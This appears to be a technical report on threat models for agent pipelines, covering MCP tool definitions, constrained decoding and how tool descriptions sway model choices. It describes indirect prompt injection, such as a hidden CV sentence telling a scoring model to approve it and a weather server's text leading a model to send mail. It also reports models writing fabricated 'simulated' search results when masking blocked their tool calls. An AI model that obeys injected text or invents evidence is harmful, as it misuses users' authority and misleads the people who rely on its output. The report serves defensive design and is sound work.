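# Threat models for agent pipelines in which one model's schema constrains another

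## How components in an agent pipeline shape one another

An agent pipeline is a system in which one or more language models, tools and ordinary programs pass work to one another. A small pipeline might be a coding assistant that searches documentation and runs commands. Larger pipelines contain several models, with one sorting requests and the others handling them. Different people usually build the components. A company may rent its model from one supplier, buy the application that runs it from another, and connect it to tools published by third parties. For the model to use these tools, someone has to describe them in words the model can read or rules a program can check, and often both.

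A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an input or output may have, including their types and permitted values. For example, one field may have to hold a number, and another may have to contain one of three listed words. Programmers have long used schemas to make one program's output fit another program's input. When a language model receives a schema, the schema also affects what the model writes. The schema's author may never have seen that model, may have made a mistake, or may want to harm the model's users.

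### A weather query, step by step

Many of the published cases involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call tools run by others. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. When the MCP project released the current version on 28 July, it counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

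Two kinds of program matter here. The host is the application that runs the model, connects it to tools and carries out its tool calls; Claude Desktop and Visual Studio Code are examples. A tool server is a program that offers tools to a host. Despite the name, it may run on the user's own computer. (Inside the host, a small component known as a client manages the connection to each server, but for most purposes it counts as part of the host.)

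The project's own walk-through, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, uses a weather lookup for San Francisco as its example. The sequence goes like this:

1. The host sends the weather server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool it offers.
2. The host pools the definitions from all its connected servers into one registry and gives the model access to it. The definitions enter the model's context, which is the text the model has in front of it when it generates.
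3. The user asks about the weather. Instead of an answer, the model writes a tool call: the name of the weather tool, with "San Francisco" as the location and "imperial" as the units.
4. The host intercepts the call and sends it to the weather server as a `tools/call` request. The model cannot contact the server itself, since all it produces is text.
5. The server returns a line of text, 68°F and partly cloudy, which the host adds to the context. The model then writes its reply to the user.

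The registry can change during a conversation. In the walk-through, the server marks its tool list as fresh for five minutes. If the host has asked for change notices, a server can also notify it when tools change. The host then typically fetches the list again and updates the tools available to the model.

A tool definition has a name, a natural-language description and an input schema. Here is a harmless one, simplified from the walk-through's example:

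```json
{
  "name": "weather_current",
  "title": "Weather",
  "description": "Look up the weather now in one place.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City or postcode"
      },
      "units": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["metric", "imperial"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
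  }
}
```

The `enum` line limits the units to two values, and the last line makes the location required. The model normally reads the name, the description and the whole input schema, including the location field's short description. The title is for people. The previous version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes such titles as "intended for UI and end-user contexts". A user typically sees that title or the tool's name, perhaps a request to approve the call, and the final answer. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that hosts do not normally display tool descriptions to users.

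This division is a habit of host developers, and the protocol lets each host decide how to manage the model's context. The current specification, in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that applications make clear which tools the model has, ask for confirmation, and show users the inputs before a call goes out. These checks are useful but incomplete, because someone who approves a call with "San Francisco" and "imperial" in it sees the arguments but not the text that led the model to choose them.

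MCP's isolation of servers has a similar gap, because it limits what a server can learn but does much less to limit what it can influence. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation history stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. A weather server therefore cannot read what a mail server returns, but its tool description may sit beside the mail tool's description in the same model's context.

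### Before, during and after the model writes

One component can shape another model's output through definitions the model reads before a call, constraints that apply while it generates tokens, and results or messages it reads afterwards.

Definitions persuade the model, which considers them along with everything else in its context. The MCP specification encourages server developers to use them this way. For example, it suggests that the description of a tool for creating shopping baskets state how long baskets last, so that the model has this information when it decides whether to create one. A model that ignored tool descriptions could not use unfamiliar tools, so the problem can't be solved by having the model disregard whatever a server's author wrote.

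Constraints during generation work differently. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding prevents the model from choosing any token that would break a schema. With the weather schema, once the model has begun the units field, it can only write "metric" or "imperial". The model may misread a description or give it little weight, but it has to follow these constraints, including any mistakes in the schema. The software that runs the model applies the constraint, even when someone else wrote the schema.

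(The vocabulary is confusing on this point. An MCP tool definition can include an "output schema", but that schema describes the data the server sends back. The specification has a note to the effect that this is unrelated to schema-constrained generation by a model.)

Results come last, and they can shape the model's next call as well as supply facts. For instance, if a call fails because the model asked for a departure date in the past, the server can return an error message with today's date and the rule that the departure date must be in the future. This influence is intended, and the specification advises hosts to pass such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. In pipelines with several models, an orchestrator model assigns parts of the work to subagent models and receives their reports as results too.

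The specification also advises hosts to validate results before the model reads them. Schema validation can confirm that the temperature is a number and the conditions field is a string, but not that the string is about the weather.

### Why text can act as an instruction

A model receives everything in its context as one sequence of tokens, whoever wrote it. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty of separating commands from data to the architecture. It explains that the model processes all tokens through the same attention mechanism, which determines how much each token affects the others, and that nothing built into this mechanism distinguishes the two. Chat formats label the user's turn and the system's instructions, but these labels are also tokens, and the model learns in training how much weight to give them.

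In SQL injection, an attacker types fragments of database commands into a web form, and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent way to separate the two, because inside the model there is only ever a "next token" to predict.

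Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate needs no access to the system, because its operator feeds the CV to the model. Researchers usually call this indirect prompt injection. Tool definitions and tool results can also carry it. It differs from jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get a model to break its safety policies, though one attack may involve both.

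Measurements inside a model give some support to the idea that the division between instructions and data is weak. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The researchers measured the distance between the model's internal representations of 300 sequences of instructions and 300 of user text at five depths in the network. The distance was about 0.61 at the input, where only the choice of words can differ, rose to about 0.91 at layer 8, and then fell at each later measurement towards the output. So the model develops a partial distinction and then loses some of it before it produces a token. I would not rely much on this result alone, because it comes from one small model and the distance between two groups of texts does not measure which text the model will obey.

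Researchers have tried to supply the missing boundary between instructions and data through both redesign and training. *ASIDE* (2025) altered the architecture by rotating the vectors that represent data, so that data and instructions enter the network in different forms. This improved the models' scores on separating the two. Shbita and colleagues left the architecture unchanged. They wrapped every instruction and every piece of data in labelled blocks, using reserved tokens that ordinary text cannot spell out, and trained two IBM models to carry out only the instruction that a separate execution block points to. Tool schemas and tool results counted as material to read, even when they were worded as commands.

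The effect was large. On a benchmark that plants instructions in the data of ordinary language tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 96.3% to 0.02% for the larger model. On a benchmark that plants them in tool results, it fell from 52.8% to 3.1% for the larger model and from 99.2% to 5.6% for the smaller. The loss in general ability was modest, averaging 1.4 points for the larger model and zero for the smaller.

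These figures suggest that models can learn the difference to some degree, but the protection is weaker than a parameterised query provides. A few attacks in every hundred still worked in the agent setting, and both benchmarks consist of known attacks, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting to the defence. Neither result tests injected text in a tool definition, the most important channel in several of the published cases. A definition can also mislead a model without giving it any order, by misdescribing what the tool is for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model itself. A cautious designer has reason to plan as if this were true.

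What an injection can achieve depends on the authority the model holds. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks it. Suppose a host connects one model both to the weather server and to the user's mail. The weather server's operator cannot send mail from the user's account, but the model can. If text from the weather server leads the model to send a message, the request is properly authorised and passes the mail server's permission checks. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and recommends reducing the likelihood of such attacks and the damage they can do, mainly with conventional code that limits what the system can do.

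### Threat models and five questions

A threat model specifies what is protected, who might attack it and through which channels, and which components are assumed trustworthy. Without one, a claim that a system is "secure" has no definite meaning.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a compact example of a threat model. The resources to protect include files, commands, network connections and stored data. The adversary controls web pages, documents, repository content or tool outputs that the agent encounters, but has no access to the model's internals. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and outside content cannot make it more permissive. The trusted part of the system, called the trusted computing base, includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms and a monitor that permits or refuses each action, but not the model. If the model attempts a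 forbidden action and the monitor blocks it, no security violation has occurred.

By contrast, *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted computing base but requires other components to validate the model's output. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because under both accounts an attacker who can tamper with the weights has compromised the system, and both the model's output and tool outputs are untrusted. A pipeline whose host accepts a server's text without checking it therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not, that contradicts both threat models.

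Not every failure needs an adversary. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define a vulnerability as a weakness that can be exploited or triggered by accident. They also argue that an attack's name explains little unless we know where the attack arose, which trust boundary failed and what authority the model had. For pipelines in which one component's text or schema constrains another's model, five questions cover most of this: who writes the constraint, which model it constrains, what that model can do, what people can see, and which component could stop a failure.

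The server's developer writes the weather tool's definition, which constrains whatever model the host runs. The developer may not know which model that is, and the host's owner may replace it later. The developer and the model's operator don't need to have a contract or any contact with each other.

The model's available actions vary most from one installation to the next. If the model has only the weather tool, a bad definition leads at worst to a wrong forecast or an unneeded location sent to the server. If it also has access to mail and files, the same definition could affect much more. David C equates the possible damage with what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A model reading a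 stranger's tool description would then have a stranger's permissions, which is safe but too limited for many of the jobs people want agents to do.

What people can see depends on whether a confirmation box appeared and whether it showed the definition or only the arguments. It also matters whether they had any way to recognise a problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats human operators as a weak link because a user may approve a request without understanding it, and an administrator may set a policy too loosely.

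Several components could usually stop a failure. The weather server can reject a malformed location. The host can refuse a call, withhold a tool or ask the user, and the model may decline to make the call. MCP's architecture makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent, but the host's developer may be relying on the model's training, and the model's developer may be relying on the host.

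## An output schema that stopped models from calling tools

Focus Technology, a Chinese company, runs an AI agent that analyses enquiries from foreign buyers. The agent has instructions to search the web for the buyer's background before writing the analysis. When the developers also required the analysis to fit an output schema, the agent stopped searching but still returned well-formed analyses. There was no attacker, and the tools and the schema each worked alone. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, traced the failure to constrained decoding, which prevents a model from choosing tokens that would break the schema.

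### How a schema becomes a mask

An application usually reaches a model through a serving framework, which is the software that loads the model and generates its tokens. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source frameworks. When a request includes a schema, the framework goes through roughly the following steps, which the vLLM project outlines in an introduction to the subject:

1. A grammar engine compiles the schema into a state machine. Each state records how far the output has got, for example "inside the weather query's units field, after the opening quotation mark".
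2. For the current state, the engine works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output.
3. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, as it would without a schema. The framework then replaces the score of each forbidden token with minus infinity, which becomes a probability of zero.
4. The framework picks one of the remaining tokens, moves the state machine forward and repeats the process until the output is complete.

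(JSON objects can sit inside other objects to any depth, and a simple state machine can't keep track of that. XGrammar, a grammar engine that works with both frameworks, uses a pushdown automaton instead, which is roughly a collection of state machines that can call one another.)

The mask changes neither the model's weights nor its scoring. It removes candidates, and the framework then scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one again. For a permitted token v, the new probability is:

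p′(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(u) over all permitted tokens u)

Here p(v) is the probability the model assigned to v before masking. Every forbidden token gets p′ = 0, and the permitted tokens keep their relative probabilities.

Suppose a model checks expense claims and, for simplicity, each verdict is a single token. For one claim, the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to "insufficient information", 0.18 to "approve" and 0.12 to "deny", but the schema allows only "approve" and "deny". Those two probabilities add up to 0.30, so "approve" rises to 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60 and "deny" to 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. The next component, perhaps a program that pays claims, will most likely receive "approve" in valid JSON, with no indication that the model had assigned 0.70 to "insufficient information".

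This schema could be fixed by adding a third value. Other omissions are harder to spot. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, says every field must be required, so a field whose value may be unknown needs a type that also allows null. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, if a developer declares a dictionary without listing its keys, the Python and TypeScript toolkits send a schema that allows Claude to return only an empty object. A later program in the pipeline could easily read that as "nothing found".

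Developers do run into this problem. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, one participant suggested giving the model a choice between two sub-schemas, one of them for cases such as "insufficient_info". The receiving program can then detect those cases, which it can't do reliably when the schema forces the model to fill every field.

### When declining is one of the options

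Adding the option helps only if the model still chooses it. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this on tool routers, which are models that pick the right tool for a request or decline when none fits. Each of 200 requests appeared twice, each time with ten candidate tools. One version included a suitable tool and the other did not, so the correct answer there was "None". Lee ran three small Qwen models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. With the same prompt, the models answered freely, with a stop after the first line, or with that stop plus a mask that permitted only the ten tool names and "None".

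The masked version correctly declined to call a tool less often than free generation in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and showed no clear change in the other two. When a request did need a tool, the masked version did better in all six. So the constraint pushed these models towards naming a tool, even though "None" was on the list.

The mask sometimes helped, mostly by making answers readable. Of the 698 cases in which it turned a wrong answer into a correct "None", 545 had contained no readable answer. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered the score by 20.0 points and the mask then restored 19.5, so comparing only the free and masked versions would have shown almost no effect. Lee also measured how much probability each model had placed on forbidden tokens. This strongly predicted how much the constraint hurt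 performance on an item, but only above about 0.48. That fits the expense claim, where the permitted options held only a small share of the model's original probability. All of these models are small, and larger ones may keep declining more reliably.

### Valid outputs in the wrong proportions

Masking can also distort the choice among outputs that the schema allows. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that masking one token at a time is not the same as taking the model's own distribution over complete outputs and keeping only the valid ones. The mask checks only whether a token can lead to a valid ending, not how likely the model is to reach one.

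*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small example adapted from Park and colleagues. A model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar accepts 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If we keep only these 17 strings and rescale, each has probability 1/17, or about 6%.

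The mask permits both digits at the start, so the model begins with 0 half the time. After a leading 0, the mask permits only more zeros, so the model produces the string 00000 with probability 1/2 instead of 1/17.

To give each valid output its correct probability, the framework would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing unconstrained, would finish with a valid output. That chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The two starting digits then have weights in the ratio 1 to 16, which gives 00000 its correct probability of 1/17. Masking in effect sets this chance to 1 whenever any valid ending exists. Computing the chance exactly is infeasible for a real language model, because that requires summing the probabilities of all possible continuations.

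Park and colleagues observed this effect in Mixtral, an open model. When they asked it for a binary string ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. When they imposed the five-digit grammar through masking, it complied only 30% of the time, because it often started with 0, which forced the output 00000. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the same bias affects masking combined with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by having a faster model draft tokens in advance.

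Better sampling is a partial remedy. Park and colleagues sample repeatedly and use each result to correct the next, which converges on the right distribution but is slow. Özgü and colleagues train a small add-on to estimate the correction from information the grammar engine already has. Averaged over their test grammars, their fuller versions came four to five times closer to the right distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of divergence, and every version took at most 1.25 times as long. But these methods can't restore an option missing from the schema. In the expense example, the exact distribution over the valid outputs is also 0.60 and 0.40, so better sampling would reproduce those numbers and the claim would probably still be approved.

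### The buyer-analysis experiment

Li and colleagues' schema left out tool calls, and they wanted to find out whether the tools, the schema or the combination was responsible for the missing calls. They tested seven models. One, GPT-5.4-mini, is a closed model that OpenAI runs on its own servers. The other six are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: four Qwen models with 35 to 397 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

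Each model received an enquiry from an American importer about 2,000 reels of LED strip lights. The system prompt told the model to search the web for the company, look up product standards in a knowledge base, and base its analysis on the results. The output schema had four fields, for the buyer's background, the product analysis, recommendations and key findings. Each model ran five times under each of three conditions, with the same prompts throughout.

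| Condition | What the researchers measured | GPT-5.4-mini | Six open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, no schema | Runs with at least one tool call | 100% | 100% |
| Tools and schema | Runs with at least one tool call | 100% | 0% |
| Schema, no tools | Runs with schema-valid output | 100% | 100%, except 80% for one model under vLLM |

The open-weight models could call tools and follow the schema separately, but they never called a tool when both were enabled. The researchers read the raw output stream as well as the parsed result, so a faulty parser could not have hidden any calls.

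The effect persisted when the researchers varied the set-up. A schema of one to three fields had the same effect as one with more than twenty. Telling the model to use a tool, in either the system prompt or the user's message, made no difference, and neither did the setting meant to force a tool call. The tool-call rate also stayed at 0% for four fine-tuned variants, trained on between 200 and 6,000 examples. The researchers ran more than 200 further queries about other companies and markets on the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and saw no tool calls.

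Tracing a request through SGLang's source code showed why. SGLang passes the schema to XGrammar, which builds the mask. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that opens with a left angle bracket. When the schema requires a JSON object, the response must start with a brace, so the mask gives the bracket a probability of zero and the model can't begin the call. Fine-tuning can raise the model's score for the tag, but the mask overrides that score, however high it is.

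(Li and colleagues go slightly too far in stating that the bracket is impossible in every state of a JSON grammar. JSON permits it inside a string. But the model would then be writing a tag within a text field of its answer, and their text search found no such tags either.)

A proposed change to vLLM supports this account. Its author, he-yufeng, reports that under the default setting, in which the model decides whether to call a tool, the model can't generate tool-call tokens when a request includes both tools and a JSON output format. According to the proposal, an earlier change had already fixed the case in which the application forces a call. Li and colleagues still measured 0% with forced calls, so that result may depend on the framework and version.

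### Search results that no search produced

A model that can't call a tool still has to fill in the schema's fields, and the open-weight models did this in several ways. GPT-OSS-20B mostly returned empty lists. In other runs, models filled in a field to indicate that a search was needed but didn't search. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model produced what the researchers call simulated retrieval. In one example, its entire entry for the buyer's background was "Simulated Web Search Results", although it had not run a search. The entry passed because the schema asked for a string in that field.

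A person reading that entry would probably notice something odd, but a program would flag it only if someone had written a check for it. Li and colleagues consider another pattern more dangerous, in which the model writes a fluent, plausible account without any evidence. An employee deciding whether to do business with the importer would have no reason to doubt it.

The host was better placed than the schema to catch this, because it executes the tool calls and can record whether there were any. Focus Technology's full production schema includes a field where the model lists the tools it used, but the host's own log would be much better evidence. A rule that rejects any buyer analysis produced without a search would have exposed the problem on the first run.

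The framework's developers could have helped too. SGLang accepted a request for both tool calls and schema-constrained output, which it could not deliver together, and returned a normal response. Li and colleagues point out that the masking is silent and that they had to trace the source code to diagnose it. They suggest that frameworks tell developers when a mask has removed tool-call tokens. An error would be cruder, but it would have alerted the application's developer, who had good reason to think that two documented features would work together.

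### Two passes, or a better grammar

Li and colleagues fixed this by splitting the work into two requests. In the first, the tool pass, the model has its tools but no schema and can make as many calls as it needs. The host adds the results to the context. In the second, the formatting pass, the model has the schema but no tools and writes the final answer. In the production pipeline, this raised the share of runs with a tool call from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls per session, and every output still matched the schema. The split requires an extra model call and uses more tokens, because the formatting pass must reread the original request along with the tool results.

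Tools and schemas can work together, because a grammar can be written to permit either a tool call or a JSON answer. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* describes a format for doing this, including tool calls in a model's own notation and responses that mix free text with structured parts. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a single request gives Claude a flight-search tool and also requires a JSON summary. The change that he-yufeng proposed for vLLM is simpler: it drops the output format when the model is free to choose whether to call a tool. This makes tool calls possible again but presumably gives up the guarantee on the answer's format.

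### How much the experiment supports

The evidence is narrower than it looks from the number of models. The main text lists five categories of business task, but according to the appendix, the comparison between models used one fixed prompt, repeated five times per condition. The appendix also refers to nine models, while the results list seven. The additional queries were tested on only one model, and all the evidence comes from a single company's application.

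Having only five runs matters less than usual for the central finding, because the mask forbids the opening of a tool call every time, so more runs would also produce no tool calls. The small sample is a bigger problem where nobody has traced the cause. Li and colleagues showed a trace only for the Qwen tool-call format under SGLang. GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron 3 Super behaved the same way, probably for the same reason.

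They are also inconsistent about the cause. In one passage they attribute the effect mainly to the models, because SGLang and vLLM gave the same result. Elsewhere they call token masking the primary cause. The evidence favours masking. Their appendix shows that both frameworks used XGrammar, so switching frameworks did not change the component that built the mask. Fine-tuning also failed, which is consistent with masking because training changes the model's scores but not the mask.

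The paper also proposes a hypothesis about the models themselves, called Constraint Priority Inversion, that a model facing both demands prioritises satisfying the schema over taking action. This could be true, but the experiment can't test it, because the mask prevents tool calls regardless of the model's priorities. One way to test it would be to describe the schema in the prompt, switch the mask off and count the tool calls, which none of the three conditions does.

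GPT-5.4-mini ran on OpenAI's own serving software, whose workings are not public, and may have succeeded because that software handles tools and schemas differently, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The result therefore doesn't show that open-weight models are worse at combining the two. A company that runs an open-weight model with a more permissive grammar might never see the problem, while another might start seeing it after changing its serving software.

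### Valid and correct

Output is valid if it conforms to the schema, and correct if it is right about the world or does what the task requires. Constrained decoding can make output valid, but this doesn't make it correct. vLLM's *Tool Calling* guarantees a function call that a program can parse, "not a high-quality one", and OpenAI's guide warns that structured outputs can still contain mistakes. The guide adds that a model will always try to follow the schema, which can lead to hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema.

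Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, measured schema validity and output quality separately over 5,400 runs of typical office tasks, such as extracting data from invoices, writing database queries and answering questions about company policy. They used one model but connected it through six Python set-ups, five of them based on popular agent libraries. Overall, 68.4% of the outputs matched the schema. Three of the libraries came close to 100%, with average quality scores between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1, while the other set-ups did much worse, so even validity depended heavily on the code around the model. Many valid outputs fell short on the automatic quality checks, especially in data extraction and policy questions, though the researchers treat these as candidate errors until a person has reviewed them.

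A tight schema is still worth having because it keeps malformed data out of the next program and can limit what an attacker gets through. The second benefit is central to CaMeL, a design that uses schemas as a defence. But a developer who stops checking content because the format is guaranteed may end up worse off than with no schema, because malformed output tends to cause an immediate error, while fabricated data in the right format can pass through much of the pipeline unnoticed.

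### Refusals and other exits

OpenAI and Anthropic both let refusals depart from the schema. Otherwise, a model that should refuse a harmful request would have to produce output that fits the schema anyway. In OpenAI's interface, the response contains a separate refusal field that a program can test for. Anthropic reports "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, and the accompanying text may not match the schema because the refusal takes precedence.

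Anthropic sends such a refusal with status code 200, which normally means success. A program that checks only the code will mistake the refusal for a result and try to parse it. If parsing fails, the program might resend the request, and Anthropic charges for the tokens each time. Anthropic also warns that a schema field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

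Refusals can also arrive partway through a response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that classifiers screen a response while it streams and can end it with the same stop reason. The receiving program may already have part of an answer by then, so it should wait for the response to end before acting on any of it.

A response can also fail to match the schema for more ordinary reasons. If it reaches its length limit, the JSON may be cut off. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of listed values, so a program that expects "Conversation topic 3" may get "Conversation Topic 3" without an error.

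The mask does not enforce every limit in a schema. Anthropic's grammar, for example, does not support minimum and maximum values. Most of Anthropic's developer toolkits move a rule such as "at least 100" from the schema to the field's description, where the model reads it as text. The model can then break the rule, though some of the toolkits check the finished response against the original schema.

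A careful downstream program therefore has several things to do, in roughly this order:

1. Find out why the model stopped, and treat a refusal or a cut-off response as its own kind of outcome.
2. Parse the output and validate it against the original schema, including any limits that the mask did not enforce, and ignore capitalisation in listed values.
3. Check the content against something outside the model, such as the host's record of tool calls or the source document.

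The program should not infer much from the absence of a refusal, because *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) reports that output constraints can also weaken a model's refusals.

These refusal channels don't solve the problem of the expense claim either, because they are for requests that a model declines on safety grounds, and a missing receipt is not a safety matter. OpenAI advises developers to tell the model in the prompt what to return when the input doesn't fit the task, such as empty values or a set sentence. This works only if whoever writes the schema has thought to allow that answer.

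## Tool descriptions that change which tool a model picks

Suppose a host connects a model to two weather servers that return the same forecasts, and the user doesn't say which to use. The model can't inspect either server's code, so it has to choose based on the tool definitions the two developers wrote. One developer can get nearly all the calls because of how its tool is described, even though both tools remain available, unlike in Focus Technology's agent, where the schema made tool calls impossible.

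In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues offered models two versions of the same tool, one with its original description and one with an edited description, and counted how often the models used each. The first version of the paper, released in May 2025 as *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, covered ten models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the edited tool 12.19 times for every use of the original, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used it 11.22 times. At these ratios, the edited tool gets about 92% of the calls, compared with the 50% it would get if the models had no preference.

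The edits changed only the tool's description. Making the server faster would not have led the models to pick the tool more often in this test, because they could not see its speed. But Faghih and colleagues were looking for edits that work, so their ratios show how far a description can shift a model's choices, and most descriptions may have a much smaller effect.

### Preferences that nobody planned

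Ordinary differences between suppliers also lead models to favor some tools over others. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) took 50 real services from an online marketplace and sorted them into ten groups of five that do the same job, such as translation or weather forecasting. Each group had 100 requests that any of its five services could answer. Each model saw every request five times, with the list rotated so that each service came first once.

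They measured bias as the share of choices that would have to move before all K services in a group had equal shares:

bias = ½ × (sum of |P − 1/K| over the K services)

Here P is the share of choices that a service receives. If one of five services gets 60% and the others get 10% each, the bias is ½ × (0.40 + 4 × 0.10) = 0.40. Across seven models, the average bias ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek was also the model most inclined to follow the order of the list, so its low figure doesn't mean it chose fairly. It scored 0.50 when the researchers applied the same measure to list positions.

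Five of the models mostly favoured the same services, so a supplier that does badly with one of them would probably do badly with the others. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request in meaning. Further training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens dominated by one service's metadata increased its bias towards that service. A supplier with widespread documentation on the web may therefore start with an advantage that doesn't appear in any tool definition.

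Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five newer models in August and September 2026: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They changed one part of the tool definition at a time and balanced the order of the candidate tools. Their short descriptions stated what the tool did, and their fuller ones also explained its parameters or return values. They didn't test promotional wording, so the twelvefold result still comes from tests on models from 2025 or earlier.

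Plain explanation in a tool's description had a large effect on which tool the models chose. The researchers' statistical model has a coefficient, β, for each feature of a tool's definition. Having the feature multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen by exp(β), compared with an otherwise identical tool in the same position. In the weather task, which had three candidate tools, β for a fuller description ranged from 1.02 to 2.49 across the five models, which multiplies the odds by roughly 3 to 12. Across all the tasks, 21 of the 30 estimates were clearly above zero and none was clearly below it.

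Input schemas usually had an even larger effect. When models chose between two email tools, renaming one tool's `to` field to `recipient_id` cut that tool's share of the choices to between 1% and 10%, probably because `recipient_id` suggests an account number rather than an email address. Renaming the field to `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. The drop with `recipient_id` disappeared when both tools had the same short description of the field.

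When a request asked to cc someone and only one of the two tools had a `cc` field, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second. But when that tool also used the name `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it only 53% to 67% of the time. In the other trials, they chose the tool that had no `cc` field and so couldn't do what the user asked.

When the tools differed only in name, their position in the list often determined which one a model picked. In trials with two tools for placing an order, all five models picked the first tool 92% to 100% of the time. The host compiles the list, so its developer also influences the choice, probably without having thought about it.

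### What developers write

The wording of a tool's description affects whether a model picks it, and many descriptions on public servers are poorly written. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers. Three models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six criteria: a clear purpose, guidance on when to use the tool, its limitations, an explanation of its parameters, examples, and adequate length. An average below 3 on any criterion counted as a defect, or "smell", which is programmers' slang for a sign of poor design. They found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions, and 56% failed to make the tool's purpose clear. Both companies' official servers and volunteers' servers had these problems.

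The 97.1% is partly due to a demanding standard, which requires at least three or four sentences. A one-sentence description of a simple weather lookup would probably fail it, though there isn't much to add. The 56% is more worrying, since a description that doesn't make clear what a tool is for gives a model little basis for choosing it.

Hasan and colleagues give the example of a Yahoo Finance server whose description mentioned start and end dates but didn't properly name the fields or give a date format. When asked about last March, a model would instead use a broad period setting and fetch several years of share prices, which made its answers slower and more expensive. A second version of the server, with named date fields and a stated format, fixed the problem.

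Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, covered far more servers, 10,831 in total. In 3,449 cases the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, and in 3,093 it left out what the tool returns. About 73% of the servers had tool names that other servers also used. This isn't really any one developer's mistake, because a name like `send_email` causes a problem only when a host connects two mail servers that both use it.

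They also tested whether better documentation gets a server chosen more often. They took ten groups of five real servers that do equivalent work and rewrote the description of one server in each group, correcting errors and filling gaps. They replaced the tool names with random identifiers so that only the descriptions could influence the choice. GPT-4o mini picked the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance, and the rate ranged from 65% to 81% across the groups. This result comes from one small, older model, but Li, Qiao and Gao found an effect in the same direction on current models. Some of the advantage presumably comes from the other servers' poor descriptions and would shrink if those improved.

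### When a model writes the definitions

Developers can also hand this work to a model. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, from September 2025, describes how the company's engineers used Claude to improve the internal tools that connect it to Slack and Asana, two workplace applications. The procedure went roughly as follows:

1. The engineers built a prototype of the tools. With Claude's help they wrote realistic tasks, each with an outcome that a program or another model could check. The harder tasks might need dozens of tool calls.
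2. An agent attempted each task in a simple loop, while the engineers recorded its accuracy, errors, running time and use of tokens.
3. The engineers pasted the transcripts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which looked for the places where the agent had gone wrong and revised the tools and their descriptions.
4. They measured the result on held-out tasks, which had played no part in the revision.

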